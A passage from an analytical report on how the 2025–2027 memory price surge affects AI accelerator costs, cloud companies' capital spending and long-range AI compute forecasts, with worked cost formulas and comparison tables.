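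Disks are a small part of cloud companies' capital spending by this method too. If Seagate has 47% of the data-centre disk market, that market is worth about $7 billion a quarter, a twelfth of flash revenue. Even allowing for data centres buying most disks but only part of the flash, disks would be 1–2% of capital spending.

A compute forecast needs to include the prices of HBM and ordinary DRAM, but it can leave out hard disk prices, because even if they doubled, a cluster would cost only 1–2% more. Doubling flash prices would add roughly 5–14%, which matters for a budget but is small compared with the uncertainty in most long-range forecasts.

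A disk shortage could still delay a project. If a company needed 300 terabytes per server and couldn't get disks, putting the data on flash would cost about $226,000 per server, nearly half the server's price. The company would probably rent storage or keep less data instead.

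## How much of the cost of AI computing is memory?

At the end of 2025, memory made up about 63% of the component cost of an AI accelerator. It makes up about a quarter of the component cost of a high-end AI server rack, and roughly 30% of what the largest cloud companies are investing in data centres in 2026. These percentages differ because each is a share of a different total.

None of them directly shows how a rise in memory prices would affect the price of an accelerator, because designers such as Nvidia sell their chips for far more than the parts cost. If the price of HBM doubled, the price of an accelerator could rise by 16%, by 63% or not at all, depending on how its designer sets prices.

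### Memory's share of an accelerator's parts

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI and covers the AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. For each type of chip, Epoch estimated the cost of four kinds of component from company accounts, suppliers' filings and analysts' reports. It then multiplied those costs by the number of chips produced each quarter and added up the results.

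| Component | Share, early 2024 | Share, late 2025 | Range if only its own cost is uncertain | Range if all costs are at opposite extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% | 60–67% | 54–73% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% | 10–16% | 9–19% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% | 11–19% | 9–22% |
| Other parts | 15% | 9–10% | 8–10% | 7–12% |

Both ranges are for late 2025. Advanced packaging joins the logic die and the HBM stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The other parts include the board and power delivery.

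The narrower range for memory corresponds to an HBM cost from about 12% below to 19% above Epoch's central estimate. The wider range assumes that memory is at one end of its likely range while every other component is at the opposite end of its own, which is improbable.

For early 2024, the narrower range for memory's share is 48–56% and the wider one is 42–62%. The wider ranges for the two dates overlap, but memory's share probably did rise. If Epoch overestimated HBM prices in 2024, it probably did so in 2025 too, and errors in the same direction affect the estimated share at each date more than the estimated growth between them.

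Most of that growth came from chips with more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 on the earlier H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. If memory was 55% of the total in 2024, memory spending grew from about $12 billion to $32 billion.

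Epoch's figures end before the steepest part of the price surge, and annual contracts kept HBM prices fairly stable in 2026. Memory's share of component cost could rise a lot in 2027. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 121% that year, which would take the share to 79% if nothing else changed. The real figure will probably be lower, because Nvidia's next chips also use a more advanced process for their logic dies.

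### Why other estimates are lower

The total in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* includes only the accelerator's own parts. It excludes ordinary processors, networking, storage, cooling, power supply and the building. It also excludes the server's ordinary DRAM, so the 63% share covers only HBM.

The consulting firm Deloitte, using data from the bank Morgan Stanley, found that memory made up about a quarter of the cost of the parts in selected high-end racks. A company that assembles racks pays the full price for each accelerator, including the designer's profit, so the total is much larger.

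Suppose an accelerator has $10,000 worth of parts, including $6,300 of HBM, and sells for $40,000. HBM is 63% of the cost of the parts but only 16% of the price. A rack with 0.75 terabytes of ordinary DRAM per accelerator, as in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, adds $11,400 of memory at Counterpoint's average price for the third quarter of 2026. If we assume the rest of the rack costs $20,000 per accelerator, memory is $17,700 out of $71,400, or 25%. This example shows that Epoch and Deloitte could both be right.

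Deloitte also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend about 30% of their 2026 data-centre investment on memory, rising to 36% in 2027. This is surprisingly high, because servers are about 60% of the $38 billion cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre. If memory were a quarter of the servers' cost, it would be only 15% of the total.

The difference probably comes from what else these companies buy. An ordinary server has no expensive accelerators, so DRAM makes up more of its cost. At $15.20 per gigabyte, a terabyte of DRAM costs $15,200, which could easily be more than half the server's price. The big cloud companies have also bought memory to keep in stock, and some design their own chips, whose cost doesn't include Nvidia's profit. TrendForce's estimate of 47% for DRAM and flash is higher still, so memory's share of capital spending is much less certain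 than its share of the cost of an accelerator's parts.

| Source | Memory as a share of | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | An accelerator's parts (HBM only) | Late 2025 | 63% |
| Deloitte | A high-end AI rack's parts | 2026 | About 25% |
| Deloitte, from SemiAnalysis | Large cloud companies' data-centre investment | 2026 | About 30% |
| Deloitte, from SemiAnalysis | Large cloud companies' data-centre investment | 2027 | 36% |

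Estimates can disagree even when they use the same denominator. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) puts memory at 40–50% of the cost of an accelerator's parts, nominally the same total that Epoch uses. With Epoch's estimate of memory costs, the share would be 45% only if all the other parts cost about twice as much as Epoch estimates. Matsuoka gives no source for the figure, which would fit the chips of early 2024 better than those of 2026. Epoch's estimate is better to use because its method and ranges are public.

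### From memory prices to accelerator prices

Three numbers determine how much an accelerator's price rises when memory gets more expensive: memory's share of the component cost (*s*), the components' share of the selling price (*c*), and the factor by which the price of memory is multiplied (*k*). For each dollar of selling price, the designer spends *s* × *c* dollars on memory, so the extra cost is *s* × *c* × (*k* − 1) dollars.

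If the designer adds exactly this extra cost to the price, the price rises by

*s* · *c* · (*k* − 1)

The designer then earns the same number of dollars on each chip. But if it wants to keep the same percentage margin, the price has to grow as fast as the component cost. That cost rises by *s* × (*k* − 1), so the price rises by

*s* · (*k* − 1)

In the earlier example, *s* is 0.63 and *c* is 0.25. If the price of HBM doubles, the parts cost $16,300 instead of $10,000. A designer that passes on only the extra $6,300 charges $46,300, or 16% more. One that keeps components at a quarter of the price charges $65,200, or 63% more. Price-performance falls by 14% in the first case and 39% in the second.

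| HBM price multiplied by | Price rise if only dollars are passed on | Price rise if the percentage margin is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8% | 32% |
| 2 | 16% | 63% |
| 2.2 (TrendForce's forecast for 2027) | 19% | 76% |
| 3 | 32% | 126% |

The first column of results depends heavily on *c*. Designers don't publish *c* for each chip, so the value of 0.25 is an assumption. If components were 40% of the price, doubling the cost of HBM would add 25% instead of 16%. The second column doesn't depend on *c*.

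If the designer raises its price by only as much as its costs rise, its profit per chip stays at $30,000, but its margin over component costs drops from 75% to 65%. That matters to its investors, so a designer that reports its results as percentages has some reason to raise prices by more than its costs.

Multiplying an accelerator's memory capacity by the price of HBM also gives an estimate of its memory cost. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, or 2,304 gigabits. At $4 per gigabit, the price HBM4 was heading towards in October 2026, that much memory would cost $9,216. At $14 per gigabyte, the rough HBM price used earlier for 2026, it would cost $4,032. At TrendForce's price range for HBM4 in 2027, it would cost between $6,900 and $12,700.

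More memory per chip adds to the effect of higher prices. The H200's 141 gigabytes would cost $1,974 at $14 per gigabyte. A chip with 288 gigabytes of HBM4 at $4 per gigabit, or $32 per gigabyte, would need $9,216 of memory, 4.7 times as much. The added capacity roughly doubles the cost, and the higher price multiplies it by another 2.3. Only the price increase is inflation, since the buyer gets more memory for the rest of the added cost.

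At these prices, the HBM in an accelerator would still cost less than the $11,400 of ordinary DRAM that a Vera Rubin rack holds per accelerator. A forecast that applies the formula only to the accelerator would therefore miss more than half of the memory cost. Server makers generally have much thinner margins than Nvidia, so they probably pass on most of the extra cost of DRAM.

### Why companies that design their own chips are more exposed

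Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres and pay partners to help produce them. The two companies avoid most of the profit that Nvidia would add, so components make up a larger share of what they pay. Matsuoka writes that custom silicon "removes the merchant margin but not the memory premium".

Suppose a cloud company's own chip also has $10,000 worth of parts, and a manufacturing partner charges $4,000 on top. If HBM doubles in price and the partner's fee stays the same, the chip's cost rises 45%, from $14,000 to $20,300. The price of the Nvidia-style chip rises by only 16% if its designer passes on the extra $6,300 without adding a markup.

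The company's own chip is still $26,000 cheaper, but the Nvidia-style chip now costs 2.3 times as much, down from 2.9 times. That change can matter if the company's own chip is slower. Microsoft (2026) says its Maia 200 accelerator delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the latest other hardware in its data centres. If that comparison covered only the chips, and Maia's price rose by 45% and the other chip's by 16%, the advantage would shrink to about 4%. The actual effect would be smaller because the rest of the server also costs money.

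This greater exposure depends on how Nvidia responds. If Nvidia kept its percentage margin, the price of its chip would rise by 63% to $65,200, and companies with their own chips would gain an advantage. Expensive memory could then encourage more companies to design accelerators, even though they would also pay more for memory.

### How much more did Microsoft and Meta pay?

In April 2026, Microsoft told investors that it expected to spend about $190 billion on capital investment in 2026, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices. Those price rises made the plan about 15% more expensive than the roughly $165 billion it would otherwise have cost. For the June quarter, Microsoft forecast capital spending of just over $40 billion, including about $5 billion due to higher component prices.

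Meta (2026) raised its own forecast the same day, from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. It attributed the increase to higher component prices and, "to a lesser extent", additional data-centre costs. Higher component prices therefore account for more than half of the $10 billion increase, but probably not all of it.

| Company | 2026 spending plan in April | Part due to dearer components | Increase over the plan without it |
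|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $190 billion | About $25 billion | 15% |
| Meta | $125–145 billion | $5–10 billion | 4–8% |

Meta's $10 billion increase may look smaller because it is measured from the company's previous forecast, which probably already allowed for some of the price rises of late 2025. Microsoft gave the full effect of higher component prices on the year, but didn't give the earlier price level it was comparing with.

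Both companies later changed their forecasts, but the changes don't make these estimates obsolete. In July, Microsoft cut its figure for 2026 to about $175 billion because of an accounting change. It began to assume that data centres last 25 years instead of 15, so fewer of its building leases count as capital spending. Its plans were otherwise unchanged.

Microsoft then spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, less than the $50 billion or more it had forecast, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). Yicai reports that about three-quarters of the spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors and accelerators, and included higher memory and storage costs, so the lower total doesn't mean that components had become cheaper. Microsoft's forecast for the year was by then about $170 billion. Meta's was $135–145 billion, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润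 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

The price rises mainly affected equipment, since buildings contain little memory. If two-thirds of Microsoft's original $190 billion was for short-lived assets, as in the June quarter, that equipment would cost about $127 billion. The $25 billion in price rises would then have made the equipment about 25% more expensive.

This is closer to the lower result of the pass-through formula than the higher one, but it isn't a good test of how Nvidia sets its prices, because HBM contract prices hardly rose in 2026 and Nvidia had little extra HBM cost to pass on. Most of the $25 billion was probably for the ordinary DRAM and flash in servers. The first real test of HBM pass-through will come in 2027, when the new HBM contracts take effect.

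The $25 billion also helps check memory's share of cloud spending. If memory were 30% of Microsoft's $190 billion, it would cost $57 billion, or $32 billion without the price rises, which implies a price increase of 78%. But the average price of DRAM was 4.5 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. If the price Microsoft paid had tripled, an extra $25 billion would imply a total memory bill of $37.5 billion, or 20% of its spending.

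Microsoft may therefore spend a smaller share on memory than other cloud companies. It may also buy memory under contracts priced well below the market, or it may be measuring the $25 billion against prices that had already started to rise. The $25 billion covers all components, so the part due to memory could be smaller still.

### What rental and cloud prices suggest

A company that rents out accelerators spreads the cost of memory over several years of use. Matsuoka assumes that hardware lasts four years, that the rest of the system adds 50% to the price of the accelerator, and that operations cost 25 cents an hour. On those assumptions, a $40,000 accelerator that draws 1.4 kilowatts costs about $2.11 an hour to own and run if it is in constant use.

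If the accelerator costs $6,300 more because HBM has doubled in price, this adds 18 cents an hour, or 9%. If the designer keeps its percentage margin and charges $25,200 more, the increase is 72 cents, or 34%. Any rise in rents beyond that must have another cause.

The price of one large lease was far higher than these costs could explain. Matsuoka reports that the AI company xAI rented its Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 200,000 accelerators, to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. That is up to $6,250 per accelerator per month, or about $8.60 an hour, roughly four times the cost in the example. The rent also pays for the building and for having a huge cluster available immediately, so it doesn't cleanly measure the price of a chip. But xAI bought its accelerators before memory prices surged, so the surge can't have raised what it paid for them.

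Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, pointed to scarcity too. She said in July that customers' demand for more computing than Microsoft could supply was visible in "some of the pricing that's occurring in the spot market for assets". A forecaster can therefore learn little about memory costs from higher rents without separating out the effect of the accelerator shortage.

Cloud companies can pass on higher costs more easily in new contracts than in old ones. Hood told investors that Microsoft was selling much of its new capacity in newer contracts whose prices could reflect component costs. But Microsoft also had $678 billion of contracted business it hadn't yet delivered, with an average duration of 2.3 years. Where those contracts fix prices, customers will see the increase only when they renew.

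The increase needed to cover the cost is also fairly small at first. Spread over four years, Microsoft's extra $25 billion is $6.25 billion a year. That is about 3% of its $214 billion cloud revenue in the year to June 2026, or about 6% of the revenue of Azure, its computing platform. But if components stay expensive, each year's purchases add another $6.25 billion to the annual cost, which reaches $25 billion after four years.

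This delay may explain why higher component prices had little visible effect on Microsoft's profits in mid-2026. Its cloud business had a gross margin of 65% in the June quarter, and the company expected a similar margin the next quarter. The margin was down from a year earlier, but Microsoft attributed this to faster growth in Azure, investment in AI infrastructure and greater use of its products.

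### Do accelerator prices follow costs at all?

Both versions of the formula assume that designers set prices by adding a markup to their costs. In a shortage, however, the price may depend on what buyers will pay. The chip in the example sells for $40,000 although its parts cost $10,000, so something other than cost is keeping the price high.

On this view, a rise in HBM prices moves profit from the chip designer to the memory maker and leaves the accelerator's price unchanged. If HBM doubles in price, the designer still makes $23,700 on each $40,000 chip, so it still has reason to make as many chips as it can get HBM for. The supply of accelerators doesn't fall and demand doesn't change, so customers have no reason to pay more.

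The Colossus lease supports this argument, and so does the concentration of HBM demand. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all the available HBM in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI. HBM supply therefore limited how many accelerators the industry could make, and when supply is the limit, a higher HBM price mainly affects who gets the profit.

But the argument is strongest if the designer was already charging as much as buyers would pay. Long queues for accelerators suggest that Nvidia may have been charging less, perhaps to keep good relations with customers it will need after the shortage. If so, it could raise prices, and higher memory costs would give it a reason customers could accept.

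Chip designers will also probably pass on some of the cost, because expensive memory affects all their competitors too. When a stock analyst asked about hardware prices, Hood said they were "really impacting everybody equivalently in so many ways". If a cloud company's own chip also becomes $6,300 more expensive, Nvidia can add $6,300 to its price without making that alternative more attractive. This points to the lower version of the formula, in which designers pass on the added cost without a percentage markup.

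PC makers had too little profit to absorb the rise in memory costs, so PC prices went up. In April, Microsoft expected its revenue from Windows licences for new PCs to fall by a percentage in the high teens, and it attributed about six percentage points of the fall to a smaller PC market resulting from the higher prices. A chip designer with a 75% margin over component costs can choose whether to absorb the extra cost or pass it on.

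For 2027, a reasonable central assumption is therefore that designers will pass on higher memory costs dollar for dollar. Under TrendForce's HBM forecast, this would make accelerators about 19% more expensive, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 76%. It is also uncertain how much of the savings designers would pass on when HBM prices fall. If accelerators are still scarce then, designers could keep the savings as profit, and the price of AI computing might not fall with the price of memory.

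## What do compute forecasts assume about hardware prices?

Most compute forecasts assume that AI hardware will deliver roughly 30–50% more computing per dollar each year. Matsuoka's forecast instead uses a lower rate if memory stays expensive. The data behind the 30–50% range end before the steepest part of the memory price surge. How much a wrong rate matters depends on whether a forecast uses hardware prices to estimate how much computing there will be or only what it will cost.

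### Where a hardware price enters a forecast

The computing that a company buys equals the money it spends multiplied by the computing it gets for each dollar:

compute = spending × price-performance

Growth factors multiply in the same way. If spending doubles in a year and price-performance improves 1.4-fold, compute grows 2.8-fold. If expensive memory keeps price-performance flat that year, compute only doubles.

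According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. AI chips' price-performance has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in price-performance gives 5.2, close to the measured 5. Some of that agreement is luck, since the figures cover different periods and training costs include more than chips. But the figures suggest that about three of every four doublings in training compute came from higher spending and the fourth from cheaper computing.

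Some forecasts express price-performance in FLOP per dollar, which also depends on how long a chip lasts and how heavily it is used. For example, a $40,000 accelerator that can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs at 40% of that speed for four years, performs about 10²³ FLOP, or 2.5 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. A higher chip price lowers this figure by the same percentage as it lowers operations per second per dollar, but the drop is smaller if the forecast also includes the cost of electricity and buildings.

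A forecast can also count chips instead of using prices. If the industry makes 10 million of these accelerators, the world gains 2 × 10²² operations per second of capacity, whether they sell for $20,000 or $60,000 each. The price determines the total bill and who can afford it, but it changes the capacity added only if it changes how many accelerators the industry makes.

### The older models needed prices for decades ahead

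Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when a training run that large would happen. Its median estimate was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). A forecast like this requires an assumption about how hardware prices will change over thirty years. Epoch AI later built a similar model, the Direct Approach, with adjustable inputs for investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute required.

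Small differences in the annual rate compound into large ones over thirty years. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, a dollar buys about 4,100 times as much computing after thirty years. If hardware instead gets 15% cheaper each year, which is Bergal's estimate for DRAM after 2010, a dollar buys about 130 times as much. Bergal published that estimate in 2020, the same year as Cotra's report, so it was already clear then that the price-performance of DRAM, an important component, was improving more slowly than that of the chips around it.

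Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) and Epoch's GATE (2025) set the compute requirement in the same way, but they also include AI doing some of the research that improves software and hardware. Progress speeds up as AI takes over more research tasks. This mechanism can account for better chips, but not for a price rise caused by a shortage.

Davidson's original settings gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence. The AI Futures Project notes that compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updating the model brings the median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

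Newer work has since replaced these models' methods. The AI Futures Project now estimates the required compute from trends in what AI systems can do, rather than from comparisons with the brain. Epoch has measured what buyers got for their money, so forecasters no longer have to rely on a long historical trend. Forecasts now mainly cover the next few years, so the price in a particular year matters more. A two-year spike in memory prices could make a forecast for 2027 wrong but would hardly affect one for 2050.

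### How fast has AI computing been getting cheaper?

Epoch AI calculates price-performance by adding up the peak performance of the chips sold each quarter and dividing by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The trend fitted to the twelve quarters from early 2023 to late 2025 shows price-performance growing by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%. Epoch multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in its number format, so that a chip doesn't look twice as good just because it uses numbers half as long.

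Price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The fitted rate is therefore sensitive to a single change of product. Price-performance rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of the data to 1.4 × 10¹² in the last, an increase of only 40% a year.

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was lower, at around 30% a year (Rahman, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*). *What you need to know about AI chips*, also from Epoch, still describes a doubling every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. The 49% rate covers a shorter and unusually good period, and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. For forecasts beyond the next generation of chips, a rate between 30% and 40% seems safer.

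Epoch's 49% almost certainly doesn't include the memory price surge yet. The series ends in the fourth quarter of 2025, and annual contracts delayed the surge's effect on HBM. The series also assigns most chips a single price for their whole time on sale. The price-performance of Nvidia's GB200, for example, rises slightly during 2025 only because inflation lowers the real value of its fixed price. If Nvidia had raised that price in December, the series would not show it.

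The exceptions are the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch estimates their price by adding up component costs and the manufacturing partner's margin, so those estimates will include a higher HBM price once Epoch updates them. The estimates for Nvidia's chips will reflect it only if Epoch finds evidence that buyers paid more.

Matsuoka explicitly ties the cost of computing to memory prices, assuming that the cost of each operation improves by 25% a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, but by only 10% if the shortage lasts until 2030. Matsuoka's projected training costs are consistent with these rates only if "improves by 25%" means that an operation costs 25% less, rather than that a dollar buys 25% more computing. A 25% lower cost is equivalent to 33% more computing per dollar.

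The table gives each rate in both forms. It includes two forecasts discussed below. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) was published with the AI 2027 scenario, and *Slowdown After 2028* is an online essay on what happens when AI budgets stop growing.

| Source | Growth in computing per dollar | Equivalent fall in cost per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman, 2024 | 30% a year | 23% a year |
| Epoch AI, across chip generations | 32% | 24% |
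| Epoch AI, purchases in 2023–25 | 49% | 33% |
| Dean | About 40% | 29% |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 40% | 29% |
| Matsuoka, memory prices normalise | 33% | 25% |
| Matsuoka, shortage continues | 11% | 10% |

Matsuoka's normal case is close to Epoch's long-run trend. Matsuoka's rate for a continuing shortage is far below every other estimate. It is useful as a pessimistic case, but it is based on an argument about memory's share of accelerator costs, not on observed accelerator prices.

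### AI 2027 counted chips first and priced them later

AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its compute forecast starts with chip production, for which Dean considered three limits: wafers for logic dies, advanced packaging, and HBM. Wafers were plentiful, so packaging and HBM limited production. Dean expected raw HBM output to double each year, then lowered this to 1.65-fold annual growth because taller stacks are harder to make.

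Chips also get more efficient, by about 1.35-fold a year for the same area of silicon. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of about 2.25-fold a year in the world's stock of AI computing. That stock would grow from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 accelerators in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean expected the leading AI company's share of the stock to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

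That calculation doesn't include hardware prices. Dean needed them only to estimate growth in spending, dividing 3.4-fold growth in compute by a 1.4-fold improvement in price-performance to get 2.4-fold. (Dean mentions 1.5-fold at one point, but the result fits 1.4.) The 1.4 was a judgement about frontier chips. Price-performance had doubled in 16 months between Nvidia's A100 and H100, which Dean regarded as unusually fast.

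The forecast also includes the full cost of owning one H100's worth of computing: $50,000 in 2023, $25,000 in 2025 and $15,000 in 2027. If the 2027 cost were 19% higher, the 60 million H100-equivalents that Dean expects the industry to make that year would cost about $1.07 trillion instead of $900 billion. The compute forecast would still be right if buyers paid the extra $170 billion.

Memory prices are a bigger problem for Dean's inference figures. To estimate how many AI researchers a company could run, Dean measured hardware by memory bandwidth and imagined a specialised inference chip for 2027. The chip has 200 times an H100's bandwidth and 17.8 terabytes of HBM4E, a successor to HBM4, and costs $600,000 to own. At the $24–44 per gigabyte that TrendForce expects for HBM4 in 2027, the memory alone would cost between about $430,000 and $780,000. Either the chip would cost far more than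 Dean assumed, or its designer would have to leave out much of the memory.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection of the computing available to each region of the world, draws heavily on Dean's numbers. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project revised its inputs and pushed back its forecast of when AI would fully automate coding. About one year of that delay came from slower expected growth in the leading project's compute and workforce. The AI Futures Project listed limits on chip production, investment and energy among the possible causes of a slowdown.

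### Which forecasts does expensive memory break?

Compute forecasts fall into three types, depending on whether their main trend is price-performance, spending or the number of chips. Many forecasts combine these trends, but the main one largely determines how a rise in memory prices affects the forecast.

A forecast that extends an old price-performance trend is the most exposed to a change in hardware prices, especially if spending has stopped growing. In *Slowdown After 2028*, rising budgets drive compute growth of 3.55-fold a year until training systems become too expensive. Staying on trend would require a $140 billion system in 2028 and a $770 billion system by 2030, and the essay calls the second amount unlikely without a large advance in AI's abilities. Once budgets level off, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4-fold a year. It would then take 22 years to repeat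 the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028.

At Matsuoka's shortage rate it would take about 72 years. Nobody expects this shortage to last for decades, but the comparison shows how much the price assumption matters once spending levels off. The later years of the forecasts in Cotra's report and the Direct Approach model have the same weakness if spending stops growing.

Other forecasts start with budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. A forecaster can extend those trends and divide the projected spending by an assumed price to estimate compute. How accurate this is depends on how companies respond when memory gets more expensive.

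When component prices rise, companies that keep their budgets the same get less computing than the old prices imply. If they raise their budgets to cover the increase, spending exceeds the forecast even though they buy no extra chips. A forecaster who converted Microsoft's original 2026 budget into hardware at the old component prices would overestimate what it bought by about 15%.

Forecasters also tend to treat spending and price-performance as independent, and the memory shortage is good evidence that they aren't. Epoch AI's May 2025 projection of how many large models companies will train used conservative and aggressive scenarios for investment, but the same range of price-performance in both. Faster AI investment drove memory prices up, so the aggressive scenario should have worse price-performance, at least for a few years. If spending doubles but also makes hardware 20% more expensive,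 compute grows only 1.67-fold.

Ignoring this correlation makes high compute forecasts too high. It also makes low ones too low, because memory would get cheaper if AI investment slowed. A forecaster could account for it by linking the two inputs, so that faster spending growth reduces price-performance until new fabs open.

A price rise has little effect on forecasts like Dean's because they start from the physical output of chips. They would be wrong if HBM production fell short, which is a real risk given that Epoch AI found HBM and advanced packaging were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. But a high HBM price alone doesn't reduce the number of accelerators, as long as memory makers sell every stack they can produce.

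Hardware prices can still affect who gets the chips, so a forecast can be right about the worldwide total but wrong about a particular company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Dean expected the leading company's share to reach about 20% in late 2027. High prices might help a rich company reach that share by pushing out smaller buyers, or keep a company that depends on outside funding from reaching it.

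Sales data already reflect any effect of prices on the number of chips sold. If a cloud company cancelled an order because memory was too expensive, those chips aren't in the count unless someone else bought them. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dean's forecast for annual production implied growth of 2.2–2.4-fold, so high memory prices haven't caused a visible shortfall. This is only weak reassurance about 2027, because HBM contracts protected accelerator makers from most of the price surge in 2026.

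### Peak operations can hide expensive memory

Even a correct series of peak operations per dollar can be misleading. Suppose a new accelerator costs twice as much as the old one, performs three times as many operations per second, and has 1.5 times the memory bandwidth. Operations per dollar rise by half, but bandwidth per dollar falls by a quarter. The new chip is probably worse value for decode, which usually depends on bandwidth.

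Real chips already show a gap like this, though not yet a decline. Epoch puts the price of Nvidia's GB300 at about 5.5 times that of the P100, a 2016 chip that launched at $5,700, after adjusting for inflation. The GB300 therefore costs about $42,000 in 2025 dollars, 1.6 times the H100's price of $26,000. Matsuoka lists memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second for the GB300 and 3.35 for the H100. The GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, and the H100 has about 90, averaged across versions in Dean's figures.

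The table shows what a dollar spent on a GB300 buys compared with a dollar on an H100. In the last two columns, the GB300's price is 19% and 76% higher, the two increases the pass-through formula gives for TrendForce's 2027 HBM forecast.

| Per dollar, H100 = 1 | GB300 at Epoch's price | Price up 19% | Price up 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Memory capacity | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
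| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

In the last column, peak operations per dollar are still about 30% higher than with the H100, while bandwidth per dollar is about 17% lower. A forecaster looking only at operations would conclude that AI computing had kept getting cheaper, even though a company running a chatbot could reasonably conclude that it had become more expensive. The 76% rise is an extreme case, but even at Epoch's original price, bandwidth per dollar had improved much less than operations per dollar.

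The obvious solution is to publish separate price series for operations, capacity and bandwidth. Epoch AI already estimates the total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips by multiplying the number of chips sold by the bandwidth of each chip. Dividing what buyers paid by that total would give a price per unit of bandwidth.

In November 2026, Epoch also introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Counting peak operations can therefore understate progress as well as overstate it. But the index measures how much capacity the industry sold, so it doesn't show whether each unit became cheaper.

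### What have the forecasters written about memory prices?

Forecasters have written more about memory's supply and share of costs than about how memory affects the trends they project. Digital Today reported that Epoch AI expected memory's share of component costs to rise further in 2026 if supply tightened and prices increased. In its November 2026 overview, Epoch described HBM as perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, and noted that demand for AI chips had raised memory prices for phones, cars and games consoles.

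According to the same overview, what matters to buyers is the cost of computation, and "it keeps falling". That cost did fall through the end of 2025, when Epoch's price series stops, and it probably kept falling in 2026. For 2027, the claim is a prediction that depends on how much of the new HBM price Nvidia passes on.

Dean discussed HBM as a limit on quantity in April 2025, before prices surged. The AI Futures Project's later updates focus on AI's abilities and how much it speeds up research. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model's input series had not changed since December, before most of the memory price surge. The project's next update, in November, was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in its feed, so expensive memory doesn't seem to have made the project more cautious.

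In the August update, Halstead was also more optimistic about AI companies' capital spending than in December. Anyone using higher spending to raise a compute forecast should first subtract the part of the increase due to higher component prices.

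## How does dearer memory change forecasts of training compute?

If memory stays expensive until 2030, the largest AI training runs could fall almost ten months behind where they would otherwise be. That estimate is based on Matsuoka's projection, and milder assumptions give a delay of two to five months. The supply of HBM may matter more than its price, because manufacturers can't build more accelerators without enough of it, however much buyers are willing to spend.

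### What would a frontier training run cost in 2030?

Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, published the projection in July 2026. It starts with a frontier training run, one of the largest of its time, costing $1.5 billion in 2026. The compute used in such a run then grows 2.5-fold each year. The cost of an operation falls by 25% a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, or by 10% a year if the shortage lasts until 2030.

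Over four years, compute grows 2.5⁴ = 39-fold in both cases, so the 2030 run costs

normal prices: $1.5 billion × 39 × 0.75⁴ ≈ $18.5 billion

continuing shortage: $1.5 billion × 39 × 0.90⁴ ≈ $38.4 billion

| Year | Memory prices return to normal | Shortage continues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 1 |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.2 |
| 2028 | $5.3 billion | $7.6 billion | 1.44 |
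| 2029 | $9.9 billion | $17.1 billion | 1.73 |
| 2030 | $18.5 billion | $38.4 billion | 2.07 |

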